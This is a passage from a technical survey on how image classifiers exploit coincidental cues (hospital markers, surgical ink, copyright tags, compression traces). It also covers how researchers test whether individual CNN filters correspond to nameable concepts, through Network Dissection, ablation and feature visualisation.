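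Simplicity is just as hard to apply to deep convolutional networks. According to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), earlier studies relied on partly artificial datasets because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper defines one for networks with a single hidden layer. VGG16 is much deeper, and counting cuts along a line does not establish whether snow is a simpler cue than a husky's face for such a network. Convolution may also affect which cue is simpler, since a filter that slides across the whole image can detect a repeated texture anywhere with the same few weights.

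The proofs by Shah and colleagues and by LaBonte and Muthukumar also assume that training starts from small random weights. In practice, developers often start from a network trained on another image collection, whose filters already respond to grass, fur or water. Which cue such a network learns to use first may depend on what the earlier collection contained, and none of these theorems covers that effect.

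## Audits of classifiers trained on real images

Theorems about shortcuts concern simplified networks, so learning whether a working classifier relies on a coincidental cue requires examining that classifier. Many of the best-known audits of this kind come from medicine. The cues found in these audits got into the images unintentionally, through the way hospitals and photographers work.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

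For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH Clinical Center and 1.0% at a network of hospitals in Indiana. A convolutional network trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

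Oddly, 0.931 was also much better than the network's score within either hospital, which was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The reason is that AUROC compares pairs of one positive and one negative case, and in the pooled test most pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network that recognises the hospital gets these pairs right whatever the lungs look like. Take a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the positive images and NIH supplied 79.9% of the negative ones, and the AUROC of a ranking with only two levels is the average of those shares:

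$$\frac{0.915+0.799}{2}=0.857$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the token was not necessary. On average, about 36 of the 49 positions in the last feature maps were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. (Each position can draw on a large part of the picture, so this does not prove that 36 separate places identify the hospital.) Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error. The researchers did not notice until they looked through the images by hand that the emergency department used another manufacturer's scanners and stored its pictures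 with black and white reversed.

None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital as a cue. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
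|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop from 0.931 to 0.815, which has other possible causes. For instance, Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, and most of its X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The Indiana figures are also imprecise, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

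Testing a classifier at a new hospital can also fail to expose a useless cue. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a network could learn to detect the tube, do well at every hospital that treats patients this way, and miss collapsed lungs in emergency room patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Hip fractures in matched patients

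If a classifier relies on who the patient is or how the hospital handled the case, its accuracy should fall when those things no longer differ between patients with and without the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues tested this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), using about 23,600 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They used a network trained on everyday photographs to convert each X-ray into 2,048 numbers, then fitted simple classifiers to those numbers.

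The classifiers could predict all 20 variables tested, including the scanner's model (AUROC 1.00), its brand (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Their AUROC for the fracture itself was 0.78. Predictions made from facts about how the hospital handled the case, without any image, reached 0.89.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested the same fracture classifier on different sets of patients. They kept all 207 X-rays with fractures and chose a similar number without, matching the two groups on more variables each time. With randomly chosen comparison patients, the AUROC was 0.77, and matching on age and sex barely changed it. Matching on all five patient variables, which also included body-mass index, pain and a recent fall, lowered it to 0.67. Adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, with a confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier was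 no longer better than guessing. Because they matched many variables at once, the experiment does not single out the scanner, the priority flag or any other variable as the cause.

The same test produced a very different result for another hip fracture detector, by Gale and colleagues, whose AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. Fewer variables were available for matching, so the detector could still have used a shortcut through an unrecorded variable. Still, a score that high leaves little doubt that it had found something closely tied to fractures. Badgeley's classifier used features that had not been adapted to X-rays, and these may have captured differences between scanners better than fractures.

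A classifier that uses patient variables can mislead a doctor even when those variables predict the disease. A doctor who knows that the patient is old and has fallen will combine these facts with the classifier's score, which may already reflect them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treats the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula reached an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

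### COVID-19 markers and surgical ink

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. In 2020, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays, largely taken from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built a second dataset from two Spanish collections in the same region, expecting fewer coincidental differences. The network trained on the first dataset scored 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. The network trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70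 on the first dataset.

The team checked whether the gap had causes other than coincidental correlations. Smaller models showed the same gap. It also remained when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, which rules out one difference in what the labels meant as the cause. The team then used heatmaps to identify specific features the models might be relying on, including the letters that mark the left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, and the edges of the image.

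To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raises the predicted probability from about one in a million to about one half. The log-odds for the positive image fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of nearly 99%. Swapping a thousand random patches of the same size showed that shifts this large were very unlikely to occur by chance. The markers therefore strongly influenced the output, but the network clearly used other cues too. These results come from single pairs of images, so they do not show what share of patients would receive a different diagnosis.

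Some of those other cues may have been genuine signs of the disease. The researchers trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. It added and removed markers, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does. Shortcuts may still explain part of the accuracy that remained on outside images. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, with an AUROC of at least 0.949 even on images from the other dataset. If more men than women test positive in both datasets, a network can improve its accuracy on both by recognising men.

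A later COVID-19 classifier did worse on a second set of patients from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report an AUROC of 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, for which collection ended eleven months later. The drop could have come from a shortcut or from a change in the patients or the disease, and these two figures are not enough to tell which.

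Dermatologists can test a suspected cue more easily than radiologists, because they can add it to the patient and take another picture. One such cue is the violet ink they often use to mark a suspicious mole before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a convolutional network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. It also detected 22 of the melanomas without ink and all 23 with it, as one would expect if ink raises every score.

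Since the moles were the same, the ink or something else that changed between the two photographs must have caused the extra alarms. The paper raises the possibility that the classifier learned this shortcut because melanomas in the training set carried ink more often than harmless moles did. Cropping the pictures to the mole cut the false alarms to three, fewer than on unmarked skin, so the surroundings may have contained other misleading cues.

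The same German team later superimposed scale bars, the small rulers that appear in many skin photographs. Four of these bars lowered specificity, the share of harmless moles that the network classified as harmless, to between 0% and 43.9%, according to an abstract that Physician's Weekly reposted.

### Sorting heatmaps to find a copyright tag

Swapping markers or adding ink tests a correlation that researchers already suspect. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method for finding correlations to test. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it.) SpRAy sorts many heatmaps into groups of similar ones, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures.

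SpRAy begins with a heatmap for every image of a class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels. Working backwards from the output, each unit passes its share of the score to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share held by unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to that unit. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 back to the first input and 2 to the second. At the end, the shares of all the pixels add up to the score.

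Next, the method shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and calculates a similarity $w_{ij}$ for each pair. It arranges these numbers in a matrix $W$, puts the row totals on the diagonal of a second matrix $D$, and computes the eigenvalues of $L=D-W$. The small eigenvalues show how many groups there are. Suppose that two heatmaps highlight a corner and two highlight a horse, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.05 between the pairs. Then

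$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&-1&-0.05&-0.05\\-1&1.1&-0.05&-0.05\\-0.05&-0.05&1.1&-1\\-0.05&-0.05&-1&1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 2.1. The jump after the second one indicates two groups. A person then opens some images from each group and decides whether what they have in common belongs to the class.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to horse photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small image patches statistically instead of learning layers of filters. SpRAy produced four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings, and the other two highlighted a photographer's copyright tag at the edge of the picture. Cutting the tag out of a horse photograph greatly weakened the classifier's response. Pasting it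 onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

According to the supplement to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, in both the training and test sets, about one in five horse images had the tag. The shortcut therefore improved the test score, and the benchmark had been widely used for years, apparently without anyone noticing.

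The deep network that the team trained on the same photographs did not rely on the tag. Its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its output. But it had learned a different shortcut. The network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the others at the borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network used it as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had missed this when going through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, but SpRAy found it, and changing the padding changed the network's output considerably. This shortcut is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse tag, which people had already found by looking at single heatmaps.

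The horse example also shows a weakness of SpRAy. One tag produced two groups because its position differs between upright and wide pictures. A cue whose position changes from picture to picture might form no group. Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) make this objection in *DORA* and add that SpRAy needs a lot of human supervision and can miss artefacts whose shape varies. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, a later paper on medical classifiers, likewise describes the method as limited to biases with a clear location, which would exclude brightness and image quality.

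A person can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes, but the work grows with the number of classes, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) considers it infeasible for datasets with very many. It instead projects the groups onto a two-dimensional map for visual inspection. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* offers a program for browsing such maps and uses it to repeat the search for the horse tag, though a person still has to recognise that the tag is irrelevant.

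### Thirteen hours with ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found a way for one person to go through all thousand classes of ImageNet in about 13 hours. They searched the features just before the final layer of a ResNet50. The score for a class is a weighted sum of 2,048 such features, and among the training images of one class, some of these weighted features rise and fall together. Principal component analysis finds those joint variations and rewrites the score as

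$$f_k(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of component $l$ to the score of class $k$ for image $x$. One component of the class "hummingbird" was high for pictures with a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training images.

For each component, the researchers also generated a synthetic picture by starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise $\alpha_l$. This works only with a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because an ordinary network produces meaningless noise. For each class, they kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. A machine-learning researcher then spent about 45 seconds on each class, marking a component as spurious if the synthetic picture and the five most typical training images all showed the same feature, that feature was not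 the class object, and the heatmaps lay mostly outside the object. After a second person checked the list, 322 spurious components in 233 classes remained.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed some of these with real photographs that contained the cue without the object. They ranked nine million pictures from another collection by $\alpha_l$ and inspected the highest-ranked ones. Four different networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some pictures of bees on a feeder were also classified as "hummingbird", although "bee" is one of the thousand classes. ImageNet's own test set would not expose most of these errors, because it is unlikely to contain pictures such as graffiti without a train.

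For 100 of the cues, the team collected 75 such photographs each and measured how well a classifier separates them from real test images of the class. A score of 1 means that every hummingbird image gets a higher hummingbird probability than every feeder image. The ResNet50 used in the search scored 0.630 on average. ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet alone and 0.910 when trained first on a larger version of ImageNet that has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus. The team included a photograph only if at least two of four networks misclassified it, so the scores can be used to compare networks but not to estimate how often any of them fails on ordinary pictures.

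### Traces of the camera

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that a viewer cannot see, such as the traces that a camera model or a JPEG compression setting leaves in the pixels. They examined vision encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features for other programs to use.

These traces can predict a label because people photograph different things in different ways. Among 40 million captioned web images that still had their camera data, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differed between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens. In ImageNet, class is weakly associated with compression settings. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association), the value is 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in the larger one.

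The researchers measured the effect by classifying each test image according to its nearest neighbours in the encoder's feature space. In one run, images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image, and all other images had different compression. In another run, they reversed this. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both runs. Accuracy differed for every encoder they compared, and the difference was larger for those trained on the larger version of ImageNet. The comparison between versions is only suggestive, because they also differ in size and number of classes.

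They therefore recompressed the standard ImageNet into several versions, in which each class had its own preferred compression setting, used for anywhere from none to all of its images, and trained a ResNet50 on each version. The stronger the link between class and setting, the more the compression of the neighbours affected the answers. Strong links also lowered accuracy on the original test images. With no link, the network's features contained almost no information about compression, and less than those of a network trained on unmodified ImageNet, so even the weak link that occurs naturally in ImageNet affects the features. Networks trained with a strong link also became better at recognising the make of the camera, although they had not been trained to do so. A heatmap would be of little help in finding a cue like compression, because it is spread over the whole image.

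### Several shortcuts in one model

A classifier may use one shortcut for some images and another for the rest, as the horse classifier did with tags and hurdles. Averaging over the whole dataset can obscure the difference between them. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, look for each shortcut separately by comparing three networks on each image. The first is the network under audit. The second, a reference network, is trained for the same task on data in which a suspect attribute, such as the patient's sex, is roughly balanced. The third is trained to predict that attribute.

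The method divides each network's heatmap into a grid and ranks the squares by heat, which gives the lists $u$ (audited), $w$ (reference) and $v$ (attribute). It subtracts from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear fit can predict from $w$, and correlates the remainders:

$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}(r_{u|w},\,r_{v|w})$$

A high $\rho$ means that the audited network's heat resembles the attribute network's in ways that the task does not explain. Each square contributes separately to $\rho$, so a map of the contributions shows where the resemblance lies. Clustering these maps, together with similar maps for the task, gives the shortcut groups.

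Achara and colleagues tested ResNets and another type of network on five datasets, including chest X-rays, skin lesions and the Waterbirds images. They found several distinct patterns within single datasets. Error rates differed between these patterns, so an auditor can start with the groups where the network fails most often. The grouping is automatic, but it needs an attribute that someone has already suspected and labelled. It would not have found the horse tag unless someone had first thought of tags. The maps are also somewhat ambiguous, because a square counts as a resemblance when both networks give it unusually little heat, as well as when both give it unusually much.

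### How far each kind of audit reaches

The ways of looking for shortcuts differ in what an auditor must already have and in how much a positive result proves.

| Method | What it requires | What a positive result establishes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing at another site | Labelled images from elsewhere | Accuracy does not carry over | The cause, and any shortcut that works at both sites |
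| Comparing errors between subgroups | Labels for a suspected attribute, or a program that searches for groups with many errors | Accuracy depends on the group | Which pattern in the image is responsible |
| Clustering heatmaps | Many heatmaps and a person to inspect the groups | A pattern in one part of the image recurs in the classifier's decisions | Whether the pattern is spurious, and cues without a fixed place |
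| Changing the image | A suspected cue and a way to add or remove it | The change affects the answer | Cues that nobody suspects |

Testing a classifier on images from another source can reveal a problem even when the auditor doesn't know which cue it relies on and can't see its inner workings. Editing the image gives the most convincing evidence that a cue affects the output, provided that the edit changes nothing else. DeGrave and colleagues therefore compared their marker swaps with random patches. They had first found a drop in accuracy, then examined heatmaps, and then edited images, using what they learned at each step to carry out the next.

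Collecting such cases does not show what share of classifiers rely on shortcuts, because researchers choose classifiers that look suspicious and can more easily write a paper about a network that mistakes ink for cancer than about one that does not. The audits with good results, of Gale's fracture detector and of the deep network's handling of horses, appear in papers mainly about failures. Neuhaus and colleagues come closest to a count because they checked every class, but they covered only one dataset, and their count depends on their criteria for calling a feature spurious. An earlier search of ImageNet with looser criteria found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, almost twice as many features as Neuhaus and colleagues found, but missed the bird feeder.

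## Measurements of single filters: whether they stand for concepts

An audit can treat a network as a whole, but logical rules have to refer to its parts. *NeSyFOLD* and related methods turn each filter in the last convolutional layer into a predicate, such as "filter 115 is active". An expert can criticise the rule "if filter 115 is active, the scene is a bedroom" only after someone has worked out what filter 115 responds to. The approach therefore assumes that each filter responds to one thing a person can name, and that the network's answers depend on that response.

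### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) gave early support to the first assumption in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They trained AlexNet, the design that Krizhevsky and colleagues entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, and then studied it. Each label named only the scene, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", not the objects in it.

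The researchers first looked for the parts of a picture that the network's classification depended on. They took photographs in which every object had already been outlined by hand, and then deleted one object at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least reduced the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the picture. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedroom pictures, the wall in 28% and a window in 21%.

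For each filter, an online worker then saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, with the responsible region highlighted. The worker named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. In the last convolutional layer, 15 filters detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. The remaining filters were less clear-cut, and 115 of the 256 did not detect objects.

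The number of filters that detected an object correlated more strongly with how often the object was the most informative one for recognising a scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in scene photographs (0.54). Training seems to produce detectors for whatever separates the classes. That is encouraging when beds separate bedrooms from kitchens, but training could also produce a detector for a copyright tag if the tag separated horses from cars.

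### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' judgement with a calculation. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. They ran all the images through a network and recorded each filter's feature maps. For each filter $k$ they set a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the feature maps to the size of the labelled images and marked the region $M_k$ where the response was above the threshold. Finally, they compared this region with the region $L_c$ that carries the label of concept $c$:

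$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

The intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels where the filter is above its threshold and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true, with both counts summed over the images. Suppose the images contain 2,000 pixels labelled "bed", the filter is above its threshold at 600 pixels, and 400 of those 600 are labelled "bed". The union is 2,000 + 600 − 400 = 2,200 pixels, so the IoU is 400 / 2,200, or about 0.18. Bau and colleagues labelled each filter with the concept that had the highest IoU, and counted the filter as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04.

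The cutoff of 0.04 is low. If only 100 of the 600 pixels lay on beds, the IoU would be 100/2,500, or exactly 0.04, even though five sixths of the filter's strongest responses fell on something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a critique of the method, objects that the overlap between filters and human concepts is weak. The overlap is weak partly because the activation threshold marks only 0.5% of all pixels. If beds covered 5% of all pixels, a filter whose strongest responses all fell on beds would still score no more than about 0.10. A low IoU can therefore mean that the filter responds to other things or that it marks only a small part of each bed.

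A later test on VGG16 showed that a filter with a low IoU can still detect a concept fairly well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, using a slightly different procedure with a 1% threshold and a segmentation program to label the concepts. The 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. One filter matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09, although no scene label mentioned airplanes. The researchers then used this filter alone to identify airplanes in ImageNet photographs, by checking whether its highest response passed a fixed value. Its accuracy was 85.6%, with airplanes and other objects weighted equally. The match is probably not due to chance, but a rule that treated the filter as the symbol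 "airplane" would inherit its errors.

Bau and colleagues measured what share of filters people could interpret by showing raters the strongest responses of filters in an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, the raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 filters, or 76%. They accepted 71% of Network Dissection's automatic labels for those 194, so about 54% of the layer's filters had an acceptable automatic label. In the first layer, the raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels because the list of concepts has few names for simple edges and patterns.

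The fixed list causes errors in later layers too. People described one filter as detecting windows, while the program labelled it "chequered". The problem is worse for people looking for shortcuts, because the list covers everyday objects and surfaces. A filter that detected a hospital's metal token would probably get no label or a misleading one.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single filters match more concepts than random mixtures of filters do. They replaced the 256 feature maps of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, and the number of distinct concepts matched fell by 80%. A later layer can undo the mixing exactly, so a network can be just as accurate with far fewer matches. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each filter's responses during training, also reduced the number of matches considerably while accuracy stayed about the same.

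### Shared filters and scattered concepts

A filter with one best-matching concept can still respond to others. In another scene network, Bau and colleagues found a filter that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. Researchers call a filter polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* as packing many features into fewer dimensions. A layer of 256 filters has too few for every kind of object, material and texture in photographs to have its own.

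Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how far concepts spread over filters. For each concept they learned a weight $w_k$ for every filter in a layer and used the weighted sum to predict where in the image the concept appears:

$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

$A_k(x)$ is the feature map of filter $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, and the bracket equals 1 where the response exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. Network Dissection is the special case where one filter has all the weight, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

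In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination of filters was at least as good as the best single filter at locating 75.7% of concepts and at telling whether a concept was present for 88.1%. Most of the exceptions had few training images or were very small objects. Accuracy at telling whether a concept was present improved up to about 50 filters for most types of concept, though scenes needed only about 15. Locating objects worked best with 16 filters.

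In many pictures of dogs, the best single filter for "dog" had no overlap with the dog, often because its response never passed the threshold. Rule extraction also turns graded responses into active or inactive, so a predicate labelled "dog" could be false for a picture that plainly shows a dog.

Concepts that share a filter can be related. Filter 66 in the same layer overlapped well with sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as selective for the torso of a farm animal. A person could learn to recognise that pattern even though English has no word for it. When filters were combined, those that matched a concept better by themselves also tended to receive larger weights, for about 82% of the concepts.

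Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017), in *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, also looked for concepts in sets of feature maps. For each labelled object in a picture, their program added one map at a time, choosing the one that most improved the overlap with the object, until no map improved it by more than 0.01. The overlap reached 0.802 for the bed in one bedroom picture, against an average of 0.315 over all concepts and pictures. These figures are a best case, because the program already had the outline of the object and chose a new set of maps for every picture, so a set that fits one bed may not fit another.

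They also asked whether the network classified a type of scene better when it recognised the concepts in it better. Over 16 types of scene, the correlation was only 0.187. Accuracy correlated positively with recognition of concepts peculiar to a few scenes (0.454) and negatively with recognition of things found in many scenes, such as walls and floors (−0.528). These two figures are weak evidence, because the researchers tried many definitions of "peculiar" and picked the one that gave the clearest contrast. The small overall correlation is a reason to test separately whether the network uses the concepts it recognises.

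### Deleting filters

A filter can respond to beds without affecting the answer "bedroom", for example if the later layers give it almost no weight. Researchers test for an effect by ablation. They set the filter's feature map to zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged and measure accuracy again.

The first large result seemed to count against meaningful filters. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each filter is for one class:

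$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the filter's average response to the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all other classes. A filter that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues deleted filters one by one and recorded how much the network's loss rose. In a network trained on ImageNet, deleting highly selective filters did no more damage than deleting others. In one trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, more selective filters tended to do less damage when deleted (a correlation of −0.428), but nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. They suggested that studying the most selective filters may be misleading.

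Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that deleting a single filter can sharply reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They deleted a filter that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 percentage points and on youth hostels by 23. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the filters in that layer, deleting the filter reduced accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Deleting selective filters tended to cause the largest losses in a single class.

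The two papers are compatible, and the second is the better guide for rule extraction because each rule is about one class. Morcos and colleagues also noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as objects. A filter that responds only to beds is selective for one object but active in several kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms.

Bau and colleagues (2020) deleted groups of filters from VGG16. For each class, they ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all others on training images. They then deleted the top-ranked filters together and measured the effect on accuracy for new images. Chance accuracy was 50%.

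| Filters deleted from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

The four most important filters matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting the top 20 lowered accuracy across all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Other classes gave similar results. This favours short rules, because the network relies mostly on a few filters to recognise a class.

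The result also shows a limit of ablation. Snow is a nameable concept and the network depends on the filter that matches it, but a ski resort in August has no snow. Deleting filters cannot establish whether snow is a core cue for "ski resort", because that depends on facts about ski resorts.

A classifier can depend on a filter without depending on the filter's response to beds. Deleting the filter removes all of its responses. If a filter responds to both beds and striped curtains, and deleting it lowers accuracy on bedrooms, the loss of its response to curtains may be the cause. Ruling this out requires a second test, such as covering the bed in the picture and checking whether the filter's response and the bedroom score both fall.

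If ablating a filter does no damage, the result is also hard to interpret, because another filter may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objects that ablation shows how a finished network performs after losing filters, which it was never trained to handle, and not whether it needed to learn selective filters in the first place. The result also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a filter at its average response did more harm than fixing it at zero. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends penalising class selectivity during training and observing the effect on the network. One such study found that less selective networks were more robust to corrupted images. For rule extraction, though, the relevant question is the weaker one of how a finished network responds to losing a filter, since the rules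 describe a network that already exists.

### Whether pictures of a filter can be trusted

Many researchers identify a filter's meaning from a feature visualisation, a synthetic picture adjusted to raise that filter's response. Simonyan and colleagues made similar pictures for whole classes. Supporters argued that feature visualisations isolate the cause of the response, whereas photographs also include whatever tends to appear with it, as a photograph of a dog's eye usually includes the rest of the dog.

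Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and chose the copy that activated a filter more strongly. Guessing gives 50%. People scored 60% with no reference pictures for the filter, 68% with nine synthetic ones, and 66% to 67% with nine photographs that strongly activate the filter or a mixture of the two kinds. The synthetic pictures therefore helped a little, about as much as the photographs did. The researchers also made the task easier by placing the patches where they would make the greatest and the least difference to the filter's activation.

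Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that visualisations of filters can be entirely wrong. They added a few units to a trained network, including one that distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures. The altered network passes on a filter's original response to photographs, for instance to feathers, but a different response to synthetic pictures, so the visualisation of the feather detector can show a donut or the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made all 512 filters of one layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. The second method worked because visualisations activate filters far more strongly than any photograph does, so an added response can stay at zero for photographs and dominate only at those extreme activations.

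Few people have a motive to sabotage a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested unaltered networks. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same filters across the layers as photographs of cats do, but it mostly did not. The team also proved that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for someone who already knows a lot about the network's structure.

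Photographs avoid this problem, but the workers in the 2014 scene study and the raters in Network Dissection saw only the images with the strongest responses, which tend to look the most consistent. Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing examples from the whole range of responses. When they did so for "dog" and "airplane", the regions marked by the best single filter made sense only in the better examples, while those marked by a weighted combination of filters were informative in most examples.

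### Sparse autoencoders

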